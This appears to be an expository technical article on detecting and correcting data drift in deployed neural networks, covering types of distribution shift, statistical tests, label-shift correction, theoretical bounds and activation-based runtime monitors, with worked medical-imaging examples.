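# Using a neural network's internal signals to detect drift and trigger correction after deployment

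## Drift, the places where it can be measured, and the possible corrections

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training on labelled examples sets the weights that govern each layer. Developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back from the same collection, so the result holds only for data of the same kind. After release, the data often change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a disease becomes more common. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data (source data) and the data it receives in use (target data). Drift is distribution shift that develops over time.

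A model under drift usually keeps returning well-formed answers at normal speed, but more of them are wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes such failures as silent. Checking the answers against correct labels would expose these failures, but labels usually arrive late or never. Researchers have therefore turned to internal signals, which are quantities from the deployed network's forward pass (the computation from input to output) or backward pass (which calculates how a change in each weight would alter the result). These signals can be used to detect drift, and some can also guide the correction.

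### Three kinds of shift in one classifier

For example, a network might read chest X-rays and output a probability of pneumonia. Here X is the image, Y is the correct label, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the label given the image.

Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). For example, a hospital's new scanner might produce images with lower contrast, while the patients' diagnoses stay the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes a change of scanner from a change in the patients' ages or sexes, because only the second changes the anatomy being scanned. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts both as covariate shift, and this broader usage is more convenient. How much accuracy falls depends on the network. If the training images already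 included plenty of older patients, an ageing population may not reduce accuracy at all.

Label shift changes the class frequencies P(Y) but not P(X|Y), the distribution of images within each class. Suppose 10% of the training images showed pneumonia and a winter epidemic raises the share to 30%. If the network outputs 0.5 for an image, and that was the right probability before the epidemic, the odds of pneumonia should now be (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, times as high, and the right probability is 0.79. The network still ranks images sensibly, but its probabilities are too low. Class frequencies can differ far more between real datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD.

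Under concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes. For example, the hospital might adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia that excludes faint opacities. (P(Y|X) also changes under label shift, as the arithmetic above shows, but the meaning of the label does not.) If the images are the same as before, so are the network's activations, and a monitor without labels cannot detect the shift. For this reason, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation (2026)* constructs drifts that leave the input distribution unchanged.

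Real data usually shifts in several ways at once. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model that is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then used on scans of older patients from ordinary clinical scanners. Image quality and anatomy both change, and the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer.

### Where a monitor can attach

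A radiograph reaches the system as a grid of pixels with a header that records the scanner, the hospital and the patient's age. A monitor can track the average brightness of incoming images or the share that comes from each scanner. This is input-based monitoring, and it works without running the deployed network. Monitoring that uses a separately trained network to summarise the images also counts as input-based, however complex that network is.

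Each unit in a hidden layer of the deployed network produces a number, called its activation, and the activations of one layer together form a representation of the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to patterns that matter for the diagnosis. The penultimate layer, just before the output, is a popular place to measure drift. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer image network that Roschewitz and colleagues use, this layer produces 2,048 numbers per image. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using a mean and variance stored from training. The difference between these stored values and those computed from current images is another measure of shift.

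The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A monitor can track the average probability of pneumonia, or the entropy of each prediction, which measures its uncertainty. For two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the network gives each class 50% and 0.06 when it gives one class 99%.

Output probabilities are internal signals because the network computes them in its forward pass, but they need a separate name from hidden-layer signals because the two miss different shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues altered the mix of scanners in samples of 250 mammography exams. A test on output probabilities detected 25% of the changes, while tests on representations detected at least 80% with every trained network they tried, including the classifier itself. When they altered the frequency of disease instead,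 the output test did better. In chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of women to men, though this is a failing only if the classifier's accuracy depends on sex.

The last place to measure drift is in the labels, when they exist. If a model predicts an event far in the future, its labels aren't available until the outcome is known, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels (2025)* points out. The labels that do arrive may be a biased sample. In an example from Castro and colleagues, doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so biopsy results provide little information about other lesions.

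Only a minority of practitioners monitor hidden layers. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, input features, model predictions and reference datasets support the widest range of detection techniques, and comparing representations (embeddings) is among the less covered techniques.

### One input, a batch, a stream

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection decides whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution, such as an X-ray of a knee sent to the pneumonia classifier. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis (2024)* gives the general form, in which a function assigns the input a score and a threshold turns the score into a decision. These detectors cannot reveal the winter epidemic, because each image in it looks ordinary.

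A monitor can detect an epidemic only from a batch of images. It might use a two-sample test to compare this week's 500 images with a reference set of 2,000 older ones. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health (2025)* argues for monitoring deployed medical models with such tests. Identifying the type of shift is harder than detecting a difference, and the paper's approach requires enough labelled cases in each class to distinguish label shift from concept shift.

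Monitoring a stream requires repeated tests, which makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on independent batches, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days even if nothing changes. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) used census records to simulate 30 days without drift. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. Small samples produce noisy histograms, and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for sample size.

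### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For comparing two batches, the most common named measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 sources and list 19 that use it to detect a change in the input data. The test works on two lists of single numbers. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of a list that lies at or below x. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

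D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose the classifier gave five reference images pneumonia probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five new images 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The largest gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, at x = 0.30, where four of the five reference values but only one of the new values lie at or below x. Two lists of five from the same distribution would produce a gap at least this large about 36% of the time. With 100 images on each side, a gap of 0.20 is enough for significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 on each side, a gap of 0.02 is enough, so the test will detect differences too small to matter in practice.

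The test handles one number per image. For a classifier with several classes, one can run the test once per class and divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With 2,048 activations, each test's threshold would fall to about 0.00002, which is one reason to compare whole representations with a single test that handles many dimensions at once.

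### Corrections, from cheap to expensive

The simplest response to drift is to leave the network unchanged. The network can abstain on a doubtful X-ray and pass it to a radiologist, or the monitor can alert an engineer. Both options take people's time, and an alert alone does not fix the problem.

The next correction is rescaling. One version re-estimates the normalisation layers' means and variances from the incoming images and leaves the learned weights unchanged; *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive (2026)* calls it BN-adapt. Another adjusts the output probabilities to new class frequencies, as in the epidemic example. Both are quick, but each can do damage when applied to the wrong kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a label-shift correction may badly distort the probabilities when the real cause is a covariate shift. It is just as easy to correct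 for a covariate shift when the real cause is a label shift. During an epidemic, the average activations move because more patients are ill, and pulling them back to their old values discards evidence of illness.

A more invasive option is to update the model's weights using only the unlabelled data it is processing. Both this and re-estimating normalisation statistics are forms of test-time adaptation (TTA). Tent adjusts the learned scale and shift parameters in the normalisation layers to lower the average entropy of the predictions. The later EATA does the same but skips unreliable inputs and penalises forgetting. Lowering entropy makes predictions more confident but not necessarily more accurate, and a model that adapts continually over a long run can collapse, assigning nearly every input to a few classes.

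A reset returns some or all of the weights to their original values. It takes almost no computation, but it comes late in this list because it discards any useful adaptation. A method called RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, typically every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++ (2026)* points out that a scheduled reset can come too early, while the adaptation is still helping, or too late, after the model has collapsed.

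Retraining with new labels is the most expensive correction because experts have to supply the labels. There may be no substitute for it when concept shift occurs. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution when the labelling rule changes for unknown reasons, other than recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again.

### How to score a monitor or a correction

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two foreign images score 5 and 3 and two normal ones score 4 and 1, the foreign image scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

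AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. Many studies therefore fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and report the share of positive cases that the detector catches. Even a detector that does well on this measure can produce mostly false alarms when positive cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 daily images are foreign, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 9 of them along with about 50 normal images.

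For streams, the main measure is detection delay, the time from the start of the drift to the first alarm. Singh counts it in days and also reports the number of false-alarm days in a month without drift. Both figures are needed because a monitor that alarms every day has no delay. Leaving out runs in which the alarm never came also makes an insensitive monitor look fast.

All these figures depend on what counts as a positive case. A detector may be excellent at detecting any change but poor at detecting harmful shift, which is shift that lowers accuracy beyond a stated tolerance. A correction is measured more simply, by comparing the network's accuracy afterwards with that of the same network left uncorrected on the same data.

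### What each kind of evidence can establish

- A theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions. Whether a given hospital's data meet them is a separate, empirical matter.
- In a controlled detection experiment the researchers create the shift, so they know when it began and can count misses and false alarms. The shifts are the ones they thought of.
- Controlled correction experiments hide the labels from the network and keep them for scoring, which gives a direct measure of gain or loss. The result can depend on the order and mix of the test data.
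- Tests of a statistical guarantee run an alarm many times on data without change. They can show that a promised false-alarm rate fails, but success on some datasets does not prove it for others.
- Language-model experiments show whether methods from image classification carry over to open-ended text, where it is often harder to say what a correct answer would be.
- Field records contain shifts that really happened, at the size and speed at which they happened. Several causes usually changed at once, and nobody can rerun the year without them.

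Evidence from live systems is the scarcest. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluate monitoring in live production.

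## What theory says an internal signal can reveal

Each layer of a network is a function of the input, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of activations does too. But the distribution of inputs can also change without changing the distribution of activations, because a network that turns thousands of pixels into a few probabilities has to map many different images to the same output. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, in *Failing Loudly*, call such cases trivial to construct but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone is attacking the system.

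### A harmful shift that leaves the activations unchanged

Suppose a network has two binary inputs. Let x1 be a sensor reading, high (1) or low (0) with equal probability, and let x2 be a switch that reverses the sensor's wiring. The correct label is x1 when the switch is off (x2 = 0) and the opposite of x1 when it is on (x2 = 1). The switch stays off throughout training, so a network that outputs x1 and ignores x2 is always right during training. After release, the switch is on for half of the readings, regardless of x1.

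Every activation in this network depends only on x1. Since x1 is still high half the time, the activations and output probabilities have exactly the same distribution as in training. The network is therefore as confident as before, but its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. A monitor on the hidden layers or outputs cannot detect the change however many readings it collects, but an input monitor can detect it from one reading with x2 = 1, a value that never occurred in training.

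This is a covariate shift, because the rule that links the pair (x1, x2) to the label never changed. Anyone who looks only at the network's representation would call it a concept shift, because when x1 is high, the label was always 1 before and is now 1 half the time. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows more generally that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for a representation that discards information, and that this failure adds an error nobody can observe without labels.

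Real networks may be more sensitive to this change than the one above. While x2 is 0 during training, a first-layer weight that multiplies it receives no gradient, so the weight keeps its random starting value unless weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) shrinks it to zero. Any remaining weight would change the early activations as soon as x2 switched on.

A more realistic worry is that a network's features capture some differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs but miss others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Nothing in training had required it to separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in its features. A detector based on the distance from each image's features to the nearest class centre had an AUROC of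 0.537, close to chance. In other tests they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector could do, and it still failed to separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but strictly that holds only for linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one might reduce it.

### A harmless shift that only the input monitor detects

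Suppose a hospital's software starts to put a grey border around each X-ray instead of a black one. If the classifier's activations do not depend on the border, the activations and the accuracy stay the same. A monitor that tracks average brightness still raises an alarm, and an engineer who investigates it wastes time.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, give a formula for the part of a shift that a model responds to. Write p for the density of the training inputs, q for the density in use and f for the model's output:

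S = −E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

The gradient ∇f(x) describes how the output responds to a small change in each input, and the other gradient points in the direction in which the data have moved. If the two are at right angles everywhere, S is zero however large the shift. For example, suppose f(x) = x2 − x1 and the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution. If the average input moves by (a, b), S equals a − b, so a move of (1, 1) gives 0, while an equally long move of (1, −1) gives 2. In a two-dimensional experiment by Kozyra and Reinert, the prediction error and S were both largest in magnitude for shifts along (1, −1), while a score based only on the density of the inputs was nearly the same in every direction.

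A value of zero is reassuring only if the correct answer does not depend on that direction. The network in the switch example is not sensitive to x2, so such a measure would stay at zero while half the answers were wrong.

### A change in the labels alone

Neither input monitors nor internal signals can detect pure concept shift, because the inputs do not change. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) ran four monitors on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by the lender Lending Club. The monitors tracked the borrowers' features and the model's scores, prediction entropy and confidence. Altering only the labels left all four readings exactly the same in every time window. None of the monitors used labels, so this result is more a check on the code than a discovery.

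Label-free methods can still detect many real concept shifts, because a change in the rule often comes with a change in the inputs. New kinds of fraud, for instance, tend to produce unusual transactions. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that unsupervised drift detectors work only when the two changes coincide. Semi-supervised detectors avoid this problem by having people label some of the new data.

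### Why a compressed signal can need fewer samples

The input monitor has a statistical weakness, although it looks safer so far because it has access to everything the network discards. Suppose we have two batches of 50 images, with each image described by 10,000 numbers that have independent noise of variance 1, and drift adds a faint pattern that raises half of the numbers by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01.

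The drift cannot be detected from any single number, because the difference between the two batch averages has a chance error of 0.2. Adding up the squared differences over all 10,000 numbers does not help much, because the drift adds 1 to the total while chance makes the total vary by about 5.7. Suppose, though, that the network has a feature that responds to this pattern by subtracting the average of half the numbers from the average of the other half. The drift shifts this feature by 0.02, which is five times the feature's chance error of 0.004. For the drift to stand out as clearly in the sum of squares, the batches would need about 1,400 images each.

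The features of a trained classifier respond to patterns that helped separate the classes. Drift in those patterns is easier to detect in the features than in the pixels, but drift in other patterns may be harder to detect in the features or may not appear there at all.

More sophisticated tests have the same problem. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of examples within each batch with their similarity across batches, and many people believed that it worked well in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traced this belief partly to a confusion between estimating the MMD and testing with it. The error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the number of dimensions, but a test also needs the true MMD to be large compared with that error.

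Earlier simulations had also made the problem easier as they added dimensions. If every coordinate's mean moves by 1, each new coordinate adds evidence of a shift. Reddi and colleagues instead held the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which fixes the average evidence that one example provides about its source. For two Gaussian distributions, this meant moving one coordinate by 1 and leaving the rest unchanged. The power of the test, its chance of detecting a real difference, then fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried. They describe the decline as polynomial and leave a complete proof to later work. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. For example, the 2018 paper that introduced black box shift detection cites it for the claim that high-dimensional tests are "exponentially harder".

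The loss of power also depends on the test and the kind of shift. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared several tests on batches of 250 Gaussian samples. MMD was among the best when the mean moved. When the variance changed, an older nearest-neighbour test lost almost all its power, while the paper's own asymmetric version kept high power at every dimension tested. This does not contradict the 2014 result, because a fixed change of variance in every coordinate supplies more evidence as the number of coordinates grows. But it does mean that an input monitor with the right test can remain effective in high dimensions.

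### From predicted classes to a correction

The most extreme compression keeps only the predicted class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed that under label shift, the predicted classes are enough to detect, measure and correct for the shift. In the paper's example, a classifier is trained when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, then one January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes, but developers can estimate it using the pattern of mistakes they measured before release.

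That pattern is the confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out training examples that the classifier assigns to class i and whose true class is j. The three-step derivation uses ŷ for the predicted class, p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use.

1. The prediction depends on the image alone. If the images within each class keep their distribution, the predictions within each class do too, so q(ŷ=i | y=j) = p(ŷ=i | y=j).
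2. The frequency of predicted class i in use is a sum over the true classes: q(ŷ=i) = Σ_j p(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j).
3. Define the weight w_j = q(y=j)/p(y=j), the factor by which class j has become more or less common. Substituting q(y=j) = w_j p(y=j) gives q(ŷ=i) = Σ_j p(ŷ=i, y=j) w_j.

With m for the list of predicted-class frequencies in use, the last line reads

m = Cw

If C is invertible, each m corresponds to exactly one w. Without a shift, every weight is 1 and m equals the predicted frequencies from training. So under label shift, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the predicted frequencies have. A two-sample test on the predictions is enough to detect the shift, regardless of how many pixels the images have.

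Suppose class 1 is pneumonia, class 2 is a clear X-ray, and C has rows (0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.40). The columns each add up to 0.5, so the training classes were balanced, and the classifier predicted pneumonia for 55% of the images. In use it predicts pneumonia for 34%, so m = (0.34, 0.66). The equations are

0.45w₁ + 0.10w₂ = 0.34
0.05w₁ + 0.40w₂ = 0.66

and the solution is w = (0.4, 1.6). Pneumonia has fallen from 50% of cases to 0.4 × 50% = 20%, well below the 34% that the raw predictions suggest.

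Lipton and colleagues use the weights to retrain the classifier on the old labelled data, counting each pneumonia case 0.4 times and each clear X-ray 1.6 times. Sampling noise can produce a negative weight for a rare class, which would reward mistakes on that class, so they replace negative weights with zero. Adjusting the output probabilities, as in the epidemic example, is quicker. Here an output of 0.5 for pneumonia becomes 0.2, provided the original probabilities were accurate. Correcting when nothing has shifted can make the classifier worse, so they suggest correcting only after the test detects a shift.

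The classifier need not be accurate, but a poor one makes the weights unreliable. If the rows of C were (0.26, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.26), the classifier would be right only 52% of the time, but the matrix would still be invertible. The same fall in pneumonia would produce m = (0.488, 0.512). Misjudging these frequencies by one percentage point could change the estimate of w₁ from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 0.43 for the better classifier. The paper's error bound depends on the smallest singular value of C, which is zero when the classifier cannot separate some classes. Garg, Wu and colleagues report in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that an alternative based on maximum likelihood gives better estimates in experiments, though the confusion-matrix method has simpler guarantees.

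A wrong assumption does more damage than a noisy estimate. Suppose the class frequencies never changed, but a new scanner cut the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier catches from 90% to 48%. It would then predict pneumonia for 0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 20% = 34% of images, the same share as in the earlier example. The equations would again give w = (0.4, 1.6), and the classifier would predict pneumonia even less often after the correction, although it already misses more than half of the cases.

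Richer signals than predicted classes can expose this error, which predicted classes alone cannot do because two equations in two unknowns always have a solution here. Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the old examples by w and comparing their average features with those of the examples seen in use. Under label shift, the two averages should agree, apart from sampling noise. Low-contrast images from a new scanner would probably make them differ by more than that.

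The derivation requires only that the predictions within each class keep their distribution, so it still holds under some departures from strict label shift, such as a grey border that the network ignores. *Learning to Test* (2026), which tests for instability in systems such as power grids, makes a similar assumption about a learned representation. This assumption is exact when only the class proportions change and approximate under covariate shift. A violation moves the test statistic by at most the size of the violation, so a small one can change the decision only when the statistic is near the threshold.

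Even without any of these assumptions, a change in how often the model predicts each class means that the input distribution has changed, because a fixed model produces the same distribution of predictions when the distribution of inputs is the same. Rabanser and colleagues found experimentally that tests on classifier outputs worked surprisingly well for shifts other than label shift.

### A bound on the error after drift

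Detecting a shift doesn't show how much accuracy has suffered. The best-known theoretical answer goes back to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, who framed it around the choice of representation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the fuller version. For a classifier h chosen from a set of possible classifiers H, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

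target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

Here d is the divergence between the source and target inputs. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this minimum. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target data exceeds the rate on source data by at most d/2. On source data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

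The switch example shows how the choice of representation affects these terms. If H contains every classifier that uses both x1 and x2, one of them is right in both settings, so λ is 0. The switch is never on in training and is on half the time in use, so d/2 is 0.5. If H contains only classifiers that use the network's representation, x1, source and target look identical and d is 0, but no function of x1 does better than 50% in use, so λ is 0.5. The bound is 50% in both cases, which is also the true error. Discarding x2 therefore moves the entire 0.5 from d/2, which can be estimated without labels, to λ, which requires them.

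Forcing the new activations to match the old ones can also increase the error. Suppose the classifier made no errors on the source data, where the classes were split 50/50, and the split then moves to 20/80. With the activations matched, the classifier still predicts the classes 50/50, so at least 30% of its predictions on the new data are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound of this kind.

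The divergence can be estimated by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. On equal-sized samples, an error rate of 45%, which is close to guessing, gives a d/2 of about 0.1, and an error rate of 10% gives about 0.8. The bound is rarely useful as a forecast and is better read as a list of what can go wrong. With a d/2 of 0.8, it allows almost any error. The omitted sampling term also grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different labellings its classifiers can produce. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for an image network, that term alone exceeds 1 unless each sample contains more than 600 million images.

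### When no algorithm can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can do without these terms in general. Covariate shift with a small divergence does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. In each case, for any algorithm without target labels and any amount of data, there is a labelling for which the error is at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

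One of their constructions places the source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny spacing along a line, all with label 0, and the target inputs at the even multiples in between. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both, so the divergence between the two sets is tiny for simple threshold classifiers. No input occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the available data would be the same. Any classifier's target error rates under these two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

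A monitor faces the same obstacle. A deployed network that always outputs 0 is always right under one labelling and always wrong under the other, and no label-free signal can tell which labelling is correct. Real images are easier than this construction because neighbouring images usually have the same label, but that is a further assumption about the target labels, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

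The paper also shows that reweighting, a standard correction, can fail badly. Reweighting gives more importance to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold is 0.7, with an error of 10%. After release, all inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.

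The unlabelled inputs are identical whether their labels are still 1 or have changed to 0. If the labels are still 1, the original classifier is always wrong, and reweighting repairs it completely by moving the threshold to 1. If they have changed to 0, the original classifier is always right, and reweighting makes it always wrong.

### Which assumptions a monitor can check

| Assumption | Where it matters | Can anyone check it without target labels? |
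|---|---|---|
| The confusion matrix is invertible | Black box shift detection | Yes, before release, on held-out training data |
| Predictions within each class keep their distribution | Black box shift detection | Partly, by comparing reweighted training features with those in use |
| Every class in use also appeared in training | Black box shift detection | No, though a new class may produce unusual activations |
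| Source and target inputs are close | Ben-David bound | Yes, with enough unlabelled data |
| One classifier can do well on both source and target | Ben-David bound | No |
| The rule from input to label is unchanged | Reweighting for covariate shift | No |

Comparing reweighted features can refute label shift but cannot prove it, because the features may still match perfectly if the hospital also adopts a new definition of pneumonia.

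A small number of labels can largely fill these gaps. With 200 randomly chosen and correctly labelled cases, a hospital can estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about six percentage points, without assuming anything about the type of shift. A label-free alarm can help the hospital decide when to collect those labels.

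## Experiments on flagging single inputs from their activations

Theory shows that a network can discard the evidence of a change, but not how often trained networks do so. Experiments can test this by giving a trained network inputs that belong to none of its classes and checking whether a score computed from its activations separates them from familiar inputs. Researchers have based such scores on which units are active, on how far the activations are from those on the training data, and on the network's outputs.

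### Recording which units are active

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero) for a given image. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these on-off patterns in three steps:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, store the pattern of ones and zeros in a layer near the output, under the image's class.
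2. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. This number of differences is the Hamming distance. If the stored pattern is 001, γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000.
3. In use, let the network predict a class, and raise a warning if the new pattern is not in the set for that class.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact chart with one yes-or-no question per unit. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns are stored. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so for wider layers the researchers keep only the units that most influence the class score.

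A larger γ produces fewer warnings. With three units and γ = 3, the monitor would accept everything. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise γ step by step on labelled validation images until warnings often coincide with wrong answers. They tested the monitor on MNIST handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 units.

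| Data | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so at γ = 2 a flagged image was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. But the monitor then flagged only 16% of the errors, compared with 69% at γ = 0.

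The validation images contained no deliberate shift, so these results measure how well the monitor detects mistakes on familiar data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequent unseen patterns would also indicate drift. For example, if a monitor flagged 0.6% of validation images but 5% of images after deployment, the data would probably have changed.

### Recording each unit's range

An on-off pattern leaves out how strongly each unit responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead store the lowest and highest values that each unit reached on training images of a class. These ranges form a box, and the monitor raises a warning if any unit's value for a new image falls outside its range for the predicted class.

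A single box per class can accept activations far from any it was built from. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five inputs and two units. The first unit's activations are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the second unit's, in the same order, are 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. Each input is therefore a point with two coordinates. A box around these points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first unit and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second, so it accepts (0.7, 0.7), which is far from all five. Grouping the first three points and the last two gives two smaller boxes that together cover an eighth of the area and exclude (0.7, 0.7). Henzinger and colleagues introduced this grouping step. Wu and colleagues added boxes for images that the network had misclassified, and their monitor returns "uncertain"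 when an input falls into both kinds of box.

Boxes take much less time and memory than decision diagrams. On the digits, Henzinger and colleagues built a box monitor for four layers in 8 seconds and checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds. The pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images for a single layer, and it ran out of memory when they monitored all 84 units of a layer.

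Both kinds of monitor always accept the training images, but a small change in lighting can push a nearly identical image outside the stored set. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses this by calculating how far each unit could move if every pixel of a training image changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. A box monitor expands its box to cover all of these values, and a pattern monitor marks any unit that could end up either on or off as "don't care". The monitor then provably never raises a warning for an image within Δ of a training image. The method can also apply Δ to an earlier layer's activations instead of the pixels.

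Cheng tried this on a laboratory race track with a network that steers from camera images. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed about the same. At ten images a second, that would mean one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of one every 16. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and a monitor can satisfy it by rarely raising a warning. Some of Cheng's monitors had no false alarms but also detected little.

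### Measuring distance from the training activations

A box treats each unit separately. If two units almost always rise and fall together, a high value of one with a low value of the other is very unusual, even though each value is ordinary on its own. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) use a picture of this case to motivate the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations.

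Let z be the vector of activations for a new image, often from the penultimate layer. Let μ_c be the average vector for training images of class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the units vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

d² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose there is one class, both units have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 1.8z₁z₂)/0.19. For the point (2, 2), where both units are high, d² is 0.8/0.19 = 4.2. For (2, −2), it is 15.2/0.19 = 80. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, and a box from −3 to 3 would accept both. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 12% of familiar images are at least as far out as (2, 2) by d², and practically none are as far out as (2, −2).

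### Scores from the output layer

The simplest output score is the maximum class probability. If the network gives its favourite class a probability of only 0.4, the input is suspicious. The energy score, as *SABRE* (2026) describes it, replaces this with the log-sum-exp of the logits:

log(e^{s₁} + e^{s₂} + … + e^{s_K})

where s₁ to s_K are the logits for the K classes. In this form, a low value is suspicious. Logits of (2, −2) and (12, 8) both give a maximum probability of 0.98, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are 2.02 and 12.02. The energy score therefore keeps the overall size of the logits, which is useful if familiar inputs produce larger logits than foreign ones.

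Networks can be very confident about inputs that belong to none of their classes. In a 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

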